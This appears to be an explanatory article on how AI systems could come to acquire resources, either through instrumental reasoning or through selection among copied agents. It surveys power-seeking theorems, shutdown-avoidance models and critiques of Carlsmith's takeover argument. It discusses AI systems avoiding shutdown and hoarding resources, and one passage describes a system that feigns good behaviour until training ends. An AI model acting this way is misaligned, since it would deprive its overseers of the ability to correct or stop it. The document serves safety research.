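# How competition among AI systems can produce resource acquisition that no single system seeks

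## Two ways resource acquisition can arise among AI systems

AI systems acquire resources when they gain control of money, computing power, data, energy or access that can serve many purposes. AI safety researchers study this because a system that controls more resources may be harder for people to correct or stop. A single system may acquire resources because it reasons that they would help it reach its goal. In a population of systems, resources can also flow to some kinds of system and away from others, even if none of them reasons about resources.

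Suppose a company asks an AI assistant to plan routes for its delivery vans. The assistant estimates that with a hundred times the computing power it could compare far more routes and find a shorter plan, so it requests more servers, or rents them with a company account it can already use. The company didn't ask it to get more servers, but the assistant sought them because they would help it plan routes. It could have done the same if its task had been to study protein structures.

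Now suppose an operator runs 1,000 assistants for paying customers, and none of them considers computing power. Because of a quirk in their instructions, 100 of them tend to end answers by suggesting a further paid task, and these bring in 10% more revenue than the rest. Each month the operator divides computing power, and the number of running copies, in proportion to revenue. The ratio of assistants with the habit to those without it starts at 1 to 9 and grows by 10% every month. Assistants with the habit make up 52% of the population after two years and about 91% after four. If they also happen to write longer answers, which take more computing power, the whole population's consumption rises too, though nobody rewarded length. Biologists would call answer length a correlated trait, one that changes under selection because it is tied to another trait on which selection acts.

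Something close to the second case already exists in the laboratory. *Economy of Minds* (2026) describes software agents that trade with one another. Agents that create value for later steps of a task accumulate wealth, survive longer and more often become the parents of new variants. In one run, the agent that executes steps left a long line of descendants because it kept appearing in sequences that ended in a reward, while the agents for planning and for searching the literature left few descendants.

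### From a goal to resources

A system is goal-directed if it chooses actions because of the outcomes it expects them to bring about, as the route planner does. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would develop "drives", which he defined as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". These include drives to improve themselves, to protect themselves from harm, and to acquire resources and use them efficiently, so on his view a system with a harmless goal may still cause harm.

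The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the idea its present name, instrumental convergence. He argued that certain things, such as survival and resources, raise an agent's chance of reaching its goal across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He avoided the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological urge, and people can have good instrumental reasons to do something, such as filing a tax return, without feeling an urge to do it.

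Bostrom also argued that an agent with a modest goal may still seek more resources. Imagine an agent that maximises expected utility (the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities) and whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it can use more resources to check that there really are 32 and that each meets the specification, and then to check again. Each check adds less expected utility than the one before, but the agent continues as long as checking uses up nothing it cares about and no other action scores higher. Bostrom also set limits on the argument. Gathering resources may not be worth the effort for agents that have no easy way to do it, or for agents that compete with others of similar power, since a late starter may find everything already taken. His clearest case is a superintelligence with no serious rival, which is very different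 from a market of 1,000 assistants. Philosophers also dispute the thesis itself, and Dmitri Gallow has used decision theory to examine whether it is true.

Developers could try to block this kind of reasoning inside the system. A corrigible system accepts correction, modification and shutdown by the people responsible for it. A myopic system considers only its immediate task or reward. A low-impact system avoids large side effects. Even if all 1,000 revenue-earning assistants had all of these properties, computing power would still move towards the ones that earn more, because the operator moves it.

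### What selection requires

Selection is change in a population that happens because some variants persist or multiply more than others. *The Units of Selection*, by the geneticist Richard Lewontin (1970), gives the standard account of when this happens. It reduces Darwin's argument to three principles: individuals differ, different kinds of individual survive and reproduce at different rates, and parents resemble their offspring in how much each contributes to later generations. These principles are usually called variation, differential propagation and heredity.

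The principles do not require genes. Lewontin pointed out that a population would evolve just as well by cultural inheritance, and that anything that varies, reproduces and passes on its traits may evolve. His simplest example involves neither minds nor cells. Spiegelman and colleagues put RNA molecules in a test tube with an enzyme that copies them, and copying errors occasionally produced mutants. When the experimenters added a substance that interferes with copying, the original molecule doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes. Without the substance, both doubled every minute. The mutant had an advantage only when the substance was present, and it needed no aim to take over there.

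Selection can occur without scarcity. If two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use, the strain that divides faster will still make up a growing share of the population. Selection among AI systems likewise does not depend on a shortage of chips.

Fitness here means the rate at which people or automatic processes keep a variant, copy it or give it resources. It has to be a rate because a type can spread by reproducing sooner, even if its individuals leave no more offspring than others. *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2007) describes a population in which every individual splits into two, but one type splits sooner and so grows as a share of the population. An AI product whose maker releases a successor every month could gain on one replaced yearly in the same way.

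Godfrey-Smith sees no theoretically important line, within biology, between natural and artificial selection, since many cases of "natural" selection already depend on some creature's preference or choice. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) extends this to AI in a table that matches reproductive success in biology with evaluation-guided selection among candidate models or agents. An engineer who reads test scores and keeps the best of ten candidates is selecting in this sense. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) expects people to do the selecting at least at first, by deciding which systems receive computing power and so which lineages grow. A lineage is a system together with the copies and modified versions descended from it. When people set the criteria and control the copying, the result is a breeder scenario. In an ecosystem scenario, selection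 arises from an open environment and copying happens outside human control. The same three conditions apply to both, but a breeder can change the criteria.

A behaviour can help a lineage of AI agents survive while lowering each member's chance of reward. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) gives an example in which all copies of an agent face the same decision. A copy that always takes the action the task calls for earns a reward 80% of the time, while a copy that sometimes does something else earns one only 68% of the time. The 68% figure fits a copy that takes the task action 80% of the time, if the alternative succeeds exactly when the task action fails (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). The mixture is still better for the lineage, because if every copy takes the task action, they all fail together one time in five and the lineage dies out. Selection for surviving lineages will therefore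 favour behaviour that no copy would choose if it were maximising its own chance of reward.

### The selection argument

Applied to resources, the reasoning goes like this:

1. AI systems differ in how much money, computing power, data, energy or access they gain or keep.
2. People or automatic processes run, copy or imitate the systems that gain more.
3. Copies resemble their originals in the traits that produced the gain.
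4. Nothing equalises the difference.
5. So resources pass to systems with resource-gaining traits, whether or not any system seeks resources.

Each premise is an empirical claim about a particular population, and each can be false.

Ranking AI systems by revenue does not show that the systems themselves differ in what they gain. An assistant with rich customers earns more than an identical one with poor customers, and replacing the second with a copy of the first would change nothing. An investigator would have to swap the systems' placements, or give them all the same customers, and see whether the same systems still earn more.

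Testing the claim about copying requires records of which systems an operator ran longer, expanded or used as the template for a new version, and why. In Economy of Minds, wealth is linked to offspring because the designers built in that link. A firm choosing an assistant may look at price, safety or an existing contract, which would weaken the effect of revenue on which systems spread. An operator who only switches off poor performers changes the mix of systems but produces no new generation to carry the change further. Godfrey-Smith considers a similar case, a population in which disease kills one type faster than another while nobody reproduces. The proportions shift, but he largely sides with those who say that culling alone is not evolution by natural selection.

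Heredity is an easy condition to meet. On Godfrey-Smith's account, parent and offspring need only resemble each other more than individuals picked at random from different generations do, and modified versions, imitation and reused training data could all meet that requirement. It is harder to separate inheritance under selection from a bias in the copying itself. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) shows how to do that. The researchers gave arithmetic problems to populations of 20 agents that all ran the same language model and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions that shape an agent's behaviour. A language model wrote each newcomer's prompt by varying a parent's. Alongside two markets, the researchers ran a neutral condition in which they removed two agents at random each round and also chose the parents at random,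 which kept variation and heredity but removed differential propagation. Accuracy in the neutral condition still rose from 38% to 67% over 25 rounds. The change was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, but it was large enough that, without the neutral runs, one could easily have credited the market with improvements that came from rewriting the prompts.

The fourth premise is the most difficult to support, because it claims that nothing stops or offsets selection over a long period. Spending caps would equalise gains, and so would rivals who copied a profitable trait until everyone had it. Lewontin observed that parents and offspring no longer correlate in fitness once a population reaches equilibrium under selection, so a population can have plenty of variation and still not evolve. Selection at one level can also cancel selection at another. He cites a fungus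 in which a mutant particle multiplies faster than the normal kind inside the cell, but any organism left with only the mutant dies. The balance between the two keeps both kinds in existence. Similarly, an assistant's habit of pestering customers might spread inside a firm until the firm lost its customers. Showing whether any of this is happening would require a long record of the shares held by whole firms and by the systems inside them.

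In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) welcome Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's distinction between breeder and ecosystem settings, but doubt that regulators can use it without measurable thresholds. They propose assessing the whole system around a model to establish when a deployment has become evolvable enough to warrant controls on copying and selection.

### How the mechanisms combine

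AI systems may vary in how much they reason about resources. If the route planner gets its extra servers and produces better plans, its operator has a reason to copy it, and the copies will reason the same way. Selection would then favour instrumental reasoning, which is part of why Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, expects power-seeking agents to do well. Instrumental reasoning can also affect selection, as when a goal-directed system copies itself onto new machines and starts a lineage.

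Selection need not produce agents of the kind Bostrom described. Deliberation uses computing time, and an operator who pays for it may prefer a cheaper system that earns money by acting on habit. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) notes that scenarios of instrumental convergence tend to involve one optimiser with one overriding goal. Living things instead serve fitness through a wide variety of partial values, such as hunger, whose weight changes with circumstances. Agents that emerged from selection might have a similar mix of values.

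A population whose resources grow each year looks the same from the outside under either mechanism, so telling them apart takes an intervention. If an operator stops all copying and reallocation, selection stops, but a goal-directed system will keep requesting servers. If the operator changes one system's task so that more computing power no longer helps, a system that reasons about resources should stop requesting them, while one that requests them out of habit will probably continue. Pilgrim and colleagues separated the two mechanisms by never telling their agents the payment rule and giving them no feedback or memory, so any adaptation to the market had to come from the changing make-up of the population.

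Several kinds of evidence bear on these questions. The main proofs about a single agent's reasoning are power-seeking theorems, which show that under stated assumptions most goals make it optimal to keep more options open. Mathematical models describe how selection changes a population over time. Economists have studied firms that survive without deliberately maximising profit, which is the longest record of selection among organisations. Some controlled experiments test whether individual AI models seek resources or resist shutdown, and others let populations of agents evolve. Researchers also observe AI systems in use, but how far operators copy the systems that gain the most is still an open question.

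## Theorems about a single goal-directed agent

Omohundro and Bostrom argued for instrumental convergence in prose. Their arguments do not establish how many goals make resources worth pursuing, or how much an agent would give up to get them. Since 2016 several researchers have tried to answer these questions with proofs. They specify an environment exactly, define what counts as choosing well in it, and work out which goals make gathering resources or avoiding shutdown the best choice.

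### A universe divided into regions

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models an agent in a universe of separate regions, each with its own set of possible states. At each step the agent takes one action in every region. The resources it sends to a region determine which actions it can take there, and an action may consume resources, preserve them or produce more. The agent scores the final state of each region and follows the plan with the highest total score. It is indifferent to a region if every state of that region gets the same score.

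The disputed case is a region that the agent doesn't care about, such as the one where people live. The physicist Frank Tipler has claimed that resources are so abundant that powerful agents would simply leave humanity alone. In reply, Benson-Tilsen and Soares define a "cheap lunch" as a series of actions in a region that never runs down the agent's resources and at some point adds to them. Building solar panels is an example, since they take energy to make and later return it. If a cheap lunch is compatible with one of the agent's best plans, at least one best plan extracts resources from the region. If those resources would also let the agent do better elsewhere, every best plan extracts them. The same holds for an agent that cares about the region a little, as long as the gain elsewhere exceeds the most it could lose there.

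In a toy example, each region is a string of positions that hold a 0, a 1 or an X, where X stands for disorder. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1 to gain a unit of energy, which permanently turns that position into an X, and it can use a unit of energy to flip a bit. Its goal is to have as many 1s as possible, and it weights some regions more than others. If a region has zero weight and there are enough 0s to flip elsewhere, the agent burns all of that region's bits, or all but one. If the region has positive weight, the agent sets its bits to 1 or burns them, leaving at most a single 0. In both cases, people living there who want some other pattern don't get it.

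The proofs are short because, in this model, extra resources can only widen the agent's choices and the agent always finds the best plan. The agent will trade with people only while trading brings in more resources than taking them would. Benson-Tilsen and Soares concede that the model may be of little use for predicting which plans a real, limited algorithm would find. The model also covers only goals that score each region separately and add up the scores, so it can't show how common resource-seeking is among goals in general.

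### Rewards, policies and POWER

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) took up that more general question using the Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, in which AI systems are trained by reward. The model has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state based only on the current state and the agent's action.

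A reward function represents the agent's goal by assigning a number to each state. A policy picks an action in every state. The discount rate, γ, lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much future rewards count, so a reward t steps away is weighted by γ^t. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected total of discounted rewards. Turner and colleagues kept the environment fixed and varied the reward function to see which actions are optimal for most goals.

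They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and write their measure of it in capitals:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E( V(s, γ, R) − R(s) )

V(s, γ, R) is the total discounted reward that the agent collects from state s onwards if it acts optimally for the reward function R. E is the average over reward functions drawn from a chosen probability distribution. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the agent's current state, which it cannot control. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns the total into an average per step, because the total would otherwise grow without limit as γ approaches 1. The formula does not refer to control over people. One action seeks more POWER than another if it leads, on average, to states with higher POWER.

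### An example with four outcomes

Suppose an agent can either shut down permanently or move to a hub, from which it can go to any one of three other outcomes and stay there. The hub gives no reward. The four final outcomes, including shutdown, have rewards drawn independently and uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and the agent knows all four before it chooses. It cares about the long run, so a one-step delay makes no difference to it.

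Each of the four outcomes is equally likely to have the highest reward, and three of them lie beyond the hub, so the best outcome lies there with probability 3/4. The chance that all three rewards beyond the hub fall below x is x³, so the highest of them averages 1 minus the integral of x³ from 0 to 1, which is 3/4. Shutdown has only one reward, which averages 1/2. These averages are also the POWER of the two states at any discount rate γ, because an agent that receives a reward r at every step from the next one onwards collects γr/(1 − γ) in total. The formula multiplies that total by (1 − γ)/γ, which gives r.

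For n outcomes beyond the hub, the same reasoning gives n/(n + 1) for both the probability and the average best reward.

| Outcomes beyond the hub | Chance that avoiding shutdown is best | Average best reward there | Gain over shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 67% | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 75% | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 9 | 90% | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| 99 | 99% | 0.99 | 0.49 |

The two quantities are equal only because the rewards are uniform between 0 and 1. If the rewards were uniform between 0.9 and 1, avoiding shutdown would still be best three times out of four, but the average best reward beyond the hub would be 0.975, against 0.95 at shutdown. The agent would usually avoid shutdown even though it would gain little by doing so. The share of goals for which an action is best is therefore a poor guide to how much better that action is, or to what an agent would sacrifice for it.

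The agent's choice also depends on how much it discounts the future, because going through the hub delays the start of its reward by one step. It avoids shutdown only if γ times the best reward beyond the hub exceeds the reward at shutdown, which happens with probability 0.75γ. That probability is 67.5% at γ = 0.9 and 50% at γ = 2/3. An agent that considers only the next step always chooses shutdown, because the hub gives no reward.

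### Why most versions of a goal favour open options

Turner and colleagues' proof doesn't need random goals. It works for any reward function over the four outcomes, such as one that gives 0.9 to shutdown and 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 to the others. There are 24 ways to arrange these numbers over the outcomes. Six put the 0.9 at shutdown, and 18 put it beyond the hub. Whenever an arrangement makes shutdown best, swapping shutdown's number with another outcome's gives an arrangement that makes avoiding shutdown best. So the arrangements that favour shutdown can never be in the majority.

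Turner and colleagues call the full set of arrangements the orbit of the reward function. Their general result requires that the futures available after a first action contain a copy of those available after a second. This means that swapping the labels of some pairs of states turns every pattern of state visits open to the agent after the second action into one open to it after the first. Under this condition, for every reward function, at least as many rearrangements favour the first action as favour the second.

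The condition is strict for an agent that discounts the future, because the two patterns must match step for step. In the four-outcome example, the delay at the hub breaks the match. For an agent that maximises its average reward over an unlimited future, only the states where it ends up matter, so the theorem covers many more environments. It follows that such an agent tends not to end up in any particular state where it could stay forever, if it has others to choose from. These models usually represent shutdown as a state with no way out, so optimal agents tend to avoid it. In the video game Pac-Man, going towards a ghost leads to a single "game over" screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of long-run possibilities open. Most reward functions therefore make it optimal not to die at once, even though few of them resemble the game's own score.

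An action that leads to a state with more POWER isn't always optimal for most goals. Turner and colleagues give an environment in which one action leads to a state with access to three end points, while another leads more directly to two of the same three. When rewards are uniformly distributed, the first action leads to the state with more POWER, 3/4 against 2/3. But that action is optimal for only a third of goals, because an agent that wants either of the two shared end points does better to take the more direct route.

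### From optimal agents to trained ones

Real AI systems rarely act optimally. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a weaker property called retargetability. A decision procedure is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if changing its settings can switch its choice from the first set to the second. The settings might be a utility function or the reward that engineers use in training.

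Their simplest case is Pac-Man with three possible ends: death by ghost, a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these ends, and death has the highest utility in two of them. The tendency to avoid death also appears in procedures that optimise nothing, such as one that picks an end at random, or one that takes a number from 1 to 6 as its setting and chooses death only for 1. A procedure that chooses death whatever its settings isn't retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

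Turner and Tadepalli also prove a lower bound on the strength of this tendency. If every setting that leads to the smaller set of outcomes can be turned into n different settings that lead to the larger set, with no overlap, then at least n times as many settings lead to the larger set as to the smaller one. In the four-outcome example, n is 3 because shutdown can swap rewards with each of the three other outcomes.

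Turner and Tadepalli also consider *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps. An agent whose goal is to have a particular screen showing after 1,000 steps will usually have to leave the first room, because far more screens are possible outside it. But DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, explores too poorly to get out, so no choice of reward can make it leave. Go-Explore, a later algorithm that explores much better, can probably be made to leave. They speculate that more capable training methods will generally be more retargetable, and that agents trained with them will therefore tend more strongly to seek power.

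Much depends on whether the procedure chooses between actions or outcomes. Suppose the player has five possible actions at the start of the game and dies unless it climbs down the ladder. For most rewards, an agent that picks its first action by a reward attached to the action itself will choose one of the other four and die, while an agent that picks by a reward attached to where it ends up will climb down. Turner and Tadepalli regard retargetability over actions as less worrying, but also as less useful in practice. They also see no problem if the agent's aims match people's, since people would want a mapmaking robot, for example, to keep itself running.

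Neither theorem describes which goals training produces. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, define the training-compatible goal set as all goals consistent with the rewards the agent received in training. They assume the agent has learned a goal from this set and then faces a new situation where it can shut down or avoid shutdown. Under some simplifying assumptions, they prove that the agent is likely to avoid shutdown.

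Training leaves an agent's goals open wherever it provides no rewards. In the four-outcome example, suppose training has fixed the agent's reward for shutdown at 0.5, while the rewards for the other three outcomes are still uniform random draws. The agent avoids shutdown unless all three fall below 0.5, so it avoids shutdown with probability 87.5%. If training has raised the reward for shutdown to 0.9, the probability falls to 27%. Whether the agent avoids shutdown therefore depends heavily on whether developers have trained for shutdown itself, and on whether that training carries over to the new situation.

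### What the assumptions exclude

Each theorem holds only under certain assumptions, and each assumption rules out some kinds of system.

- The agent in Turner and colleagues' theorems acts optimally. This excludes systems that act on habit and systems that can't find the best plan. There is a policy under which you pick the winning lottery ticket, but nobody would say you have the power to win the lottery. In an appendix they therefore average over the best policies that the agent knows. In one environment the agent can find three of five outcomes easily, while the other two lie behind two actions in an astronomically large set. With uniform rewards, its power in this sense is 1/2 if it acts at random, 3/4 once it has found the three easy outcomes, and 5/6 if it finds all five.
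- Either the goals come from a probability distribution or the theorem counts every rearrangement of a reward function once. This leaves out what developers do to make some goals more likely than others. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, though they add that it may be hard to find one that gives no incentive for harmful power-seeking.
- The agent knows the environment and can see its full state. This excludes an agent that isn't sure whether the off switch works, or has to learn by trial what its actions do. The person applying the theorem also needs to know the environment well enough to check that one set of futures contains a copy of another.
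- Rewards attach to states. A goal that depends on how an outcome came about, such as finishing a task without breaking a promise, fits only if the states record the relevant history.
- Shutdown is usually a single state with a single reward. An agent that cares about what happens in the world after it has gone might see shutdown as many outcomes, some much better than others.

Turner and Tadepalli drop the assumption of optimality, and Krakovna and Kramar narrow the set of goals, but the last two assumptions matter most in the philosophical criticism.

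### Carlsmith's argument and its use of the theorems

People often want the theorems in order to support a larger argument, which Joe Carlsmith has set out in the greatest detail. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, restates it as six claims about the period up to 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build relevantly powerful AI systems that act as agents.
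2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
3. It will be much harder to build aligned ones than to build misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some of the misaligned ones will seek power over people in high-impact ways.
5. This will grow until humanity as a whole has lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith makes each claim conditional on the ones before it. The third and fourth rely on instrumental convergence. If power helps with most goals, it will be hard to find useful goals that give no reason to seek it, and systems with faulty goals will tend to seek power.

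In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Carlsmith considers the objection that people seek power because evolution often selected for it directly, and that AI systems will not share this history. He replies that his argument starts from the usefulness of power, which gives any system with a problematic objective an incentive to gain it, and not from human behaviour. He adds that some proposed ways of training AI resemble evolution in certain respects. He takes more seriously a stronger version of the objection, which holds that training systems out of unwanted power-seeking may not be very hard if developers try, since human evolution involved no such effort.

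Carlsmith's main reply treats instrumental reasoning as enough on its own, without any history of selection. The philosophers Gallow and Thorstad argue that the theorems fall well short of the proof he needs. Another philosopher, Christian Tarsney, defends a weaker claim.

### Do random goals favour resources?

In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and asks whether rationality alone makes some of her choices more likely than others. He finds that Sia will tend to leave less to chance, to preserve her current desires, and to make choices that give her more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, cognitive improvement, new technology or resources.

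Gallow also separates having something from pursuing it. Being a billionaire would help him reach his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. An agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to hoard resources first, since that would only delay the milk. Some people answer that acquiring things would cost a superintelligence very little. Gallow replies that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so this answer already assumes something about the superintelligence's desires.

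The four-outcome model can show how much it matters when gaining options reduces an agent's reward. Suppose an agent can already reach three outcomes without losing any reward, and can open up six more. If opening them doesn't reduce its reward, the best outcome is among the new ones for 67% of goals. If opening them reduces its reward by 0.1, on a scale where the best possible reward is 1, the agent should do so for only 47% of goals, and if the reduction is 0.2, for 31%. An observer who looked only at how useful the six extra outcomes are would overestimate how many agents open them.

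One reply to Gallow is that the bias he finds, towards choices that leave more choices later, is close to what Turner and colleagues proved. The disagreement is over whether gathering resources, or surviving, leaves more choices in the decisions that AI systems will face. It does in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's universe, where resources never restrict what the agent can do and often yield at least as much as the agent used to get them, but not in the milk delivery. Gallow says that some of his own results depend on which decision Sia faces, and he knows of no natural way to assign probabilities to all possible decisions. How much a particular system must give up to get resources, and how much they add to what it can do, remain empirical questions.

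### Do the theorems predict what an agent will do?

Thorstad distinguishes three claims that people often conflate: that certain things, such as money, would help an agent reach its goals; that agents will pursue those things; and that agents will pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control. For example, he has many uses for money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and the rule of law. Carlsmith's argument needs the third and strongest claim, and Thorstad thinks that neither the informal arguments nor the theorems establish it.

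The theorems give somewhat more support than this might suggest for the step from an action being useful to an agent pursuing it. Turner and colleagues prove results about which actions are optimal, and an optimal action already reflects everything the agent's reward function rewards or penalizes. In their setting, a dislike of robbing banks would be a low reward for the states that involve robbery. The theorems give much less support for claims about degree, as the version of the example with rewards between 0.9 and 1 shows.

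Thorstad also objects that the theorems bear on the wrong premise. They concern avoiding shutdown, which helps explain why people couldn't easily stop a system that was already trying to disempower them, but not why a system would try. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents would accumulate resources at other agents' expense. This is a fair criticism of the theorems as support for Carlsmith's argument. Resistance to shutdown still affects whether people could correct or switch off a system, even if the system has no further goals.

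He also objects to how the theorems count outcomes. Suppose developers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. In the four-outcome example, adding nine such states would leave only three of the twelve outcomes outside Dreamland, so avoiding Dreamland would be best for just 25% of goals. If the theorems are a good guide to behaviour, developers could remove the danger by adding Dreamland to the agent's options. But if a sophisticated agent would see that the states in Dreamland are all much alike, the number of states is a bad guide to what agents do, and so it was a bad guide for shutdown too.

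Defenders of the theorems can accept the second conclusion and still keep part of the result. An agent's goals are more likely to distinguish between outcomes that differ in the wider world, such as in how many paperclips exist, than between different numbers of sheep. A distribution over goals that reflected this would give little weight to the size of Dreamland, and could still favour access to the wider world. But choosing such a distribution means assuming something about the agent's goals, which the theorems had seemed to avoid.

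The broadest objection is that rearranging an agent's goals tells us little about the agent. An agent with a reward of 0.9 for shutdown will shut itself down, even though 18 of the 24 arrangements of its rewards would make it avoid shutdown. The count matters only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of those other arrangements. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Adding blackmail and murder to his options creates many more arrangements that favour crime, but it hardly makes him more likely to commit one. He argues that similar reasoning applies to an intelligent system that learns values reasonably well from reasonably good training.

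He supports this by citing language models' knowledge of morality. When he asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine itself as a superintelligence with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, it refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up research. This is some evidence that such a model doesn't take a badly stated goal literally. It is weaker evidence about what a system would do when acting on its own, which experiments on real models test more directly.

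*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues, by contrast, that training could strengthen the wrong goals. On this account, an AI system with a broad, misaligned goal behaves well as long as it predicts that its supervisors would penalise anything else. Its good behaviour earns high reward, which reinforces the misaligned goal. Once it detects that training is over, it seeks power more openly. If this is right, training might produce power-seeking goals more often than a random draw would. The argument assumes that the misaligned goal has already formed and that the system can tell training from deployment. No theorem in this section establishes either assumption for real systems.

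### Predictions before the goals are known

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, agrees with Gallow and with an earlier version of Thorstad's paper that nobody had yet given a satisfactory general proof that agents pursue power by default. The existing theorems assume particular kinds of goal, usually a discounted sum of rewards, and particular kinds of environment. But Tarsney points out that Gallow and Thorstad mainly find that the idea lacks support, and don't claim to refute it. He sets out to prove the part of it he thinks is right.

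Tarsney's agent moves through a decision tree, in which some branches depend on its choices and others on chance, until it reaches a final outcome. It maximises expected utility, and its utility function can rank the final outcomes in any way. To represent ignorance about the agent's goals, he uses probability distributions over utility functions that treat all outcomes alike and don't rule out any region of possible utilities. He defines power in several ways and shows that, under each definition, power is to some degree a convergent instrumental goal.

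He then proves that neither power nor any other convergent goal ranks all the options an agent might face, so in many situations the earlier theorem makes no prediction without some knowledge of what the agent wants.

Two actions can't always be ranked by how much power they give an agent. In a small example, there are seven final outcomes, one of which is shutdown. A safe action guarantees a choice between two of the other outcomes. A risky action gives an even chance of either choosing among the remaining four or ending in shutdown. Some agents want exactly one outcome, which has utility 1, while the rest have utility 0. The risky action is better for five of these seven possible goals, since the agent may want shutdown or any of the four outcomes that only the risky action can offer. Other agents want to avoid exactly one outcome, which has utility 0, while the rest have utility 1. For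 them the safe action is never worse, and it is better when the outcome to avoid is shutdown. Each group has one goal for each of the seven outcomes, so neither group favors any outcome overall. An observer who doesn't know which kind of goal the agent has can't tell which action offers it more power.

If another action guaranteed a free choice among all seven outcomes, it would be at least as good as either of the others for every possible goal. Tarsney concludes that convergence predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. This fits Bostrom's case of a superintelligence without rivals. Convergence gives much less guidance about an ordinary assistant choosing between, say, more servers and access to a new database, because each helps with some goals and not others.

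Tarsney thinks the argument from his result to catastrophe needs two further premises. The first is that developers can't be very confident, before deployment, that they have trained the default tendency out of a system. The second is that a superhuman agent that values power poses a catastrophic risk. He isn't sure how much weight the whole argument deserves, partly because it is unclear whether reliable alignment will be hard.

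### One agent and no rivals

All these models have a single decision-maker, and other people and AI systems appear only as part of the rule that determines what happens next. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that their model can include other agents only to the extent that the main agent can predict the effects of its actions in the regions where those agents are. They list competition between similarly powerful agents as future work. Turner and colleagues write that they do not yet formally understand whether, when or why POWER-seeking policies tend to disempower other agents.

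The theorems don't model scarcity caused by rivals. In the four-outcome example, the three outcomes beyond the hub stay available until the agent gets there. If a faster rival takes one of them at random, the chance that avoiding shutdown is best falls from 75% to 67%. If the rival wants the same things and takes the agent's favourite of the three, the chance falls to 50%. If the rival also responds to the agent's choices, neither can work out its best action without considering the other's, and the problem needs game theory.

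The theorems also leave out copying, since nothing in a Markov decision process makes agents with one goal more numerous than agents with another. When Turner and colleagues prove something about "most" reward functions, they mean a share of possible goals, with every rearrangement counted once, not a share of the systems people are running. Suppose 100 agents with random goals each faced the four-outcome choice. About 75 would avoid shutdown, and only those 75 would still be running for an operator to copy.

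## Mathematical models of selection among agents

Models of selection describe how agents are copied, which the theorems about a single agent leave out. A modeller needs to know only how fast each kind of agent's resources grow and how closely its copies resemble it.

### How shares change when growth rates differ

Suppose some agents, the carriers, have a trait that makes their resources grow by 10% a round, while everyone else's grow by 5%. Agents spend their resources on running copies of themselves, so a type with twice the resources has twice the copies. The carriers start with 1 of the 100 units of resources. After one round they have 1.10 units and the others have 103.95, so the carriers' share rises from 1% to 1.047%.

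In general, a group with share p and growth factor w (1.10 for the carriers) has a new share of

p′ = p × w / w̄

where w̄ is the average growth factor, weighted by share. In the first round w̄ is 1.0505. A group gains share whenever it grows faster than the average. The version for continuous time is the replicator equation, which *Mathematical Models of Evolution and Replicator Systems Dynamics* (2026) interprets in the same way: a type's share grows, relative to its size, at a rate equal to its fitness minus the mean fitness of the population.

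The ratio of carriers' resources to everyone else's starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.10/1.05, or 1.0476, every round. The carriers hold half of all resources when the ratio reaches 1, which takes 99 rounds (ln 99 / ln 1.0476 = 98.8). They hold 99% when the ratio reaches 99, after 198 rounds.

The first round adds only 0.05 percentage points to the carriers' share, while a round near the halfway point adds 1.2. After 30 rounds the carriers still hold less than 4%, so someone checking then could easily miss the trend. The other agents' resources never shrink. By round 99 those agents have about 125 times what they started with, but they hold only half of the total.

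| Change to the example | Carriers' share after one round | Rounds to reach half | Rounds to reach 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (10% against 5%) | 1.047% | 99 | 198 |
| Gap halved (7.5% against 5%) | 1.024% | 196 | 391 |
| Gap removed (both 5%) | 1% | never | never |
| 2% of carriers' copies lose the trait each round | 1.026% | 233 | never (levels off at 56%) |
| 10% of carriers' copies lose the trait each round | 0.942% | never | never (dies out) |

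Halving the gap in growth rates roughly doubles the time the carriers need to reach half. That time depends on the ratio of the growth factors, so with the same five-point gap, the carriers take longer when everyone is growing fast. If the carriers grow by 60% per round and the others by 55%, they need 145 rounds.

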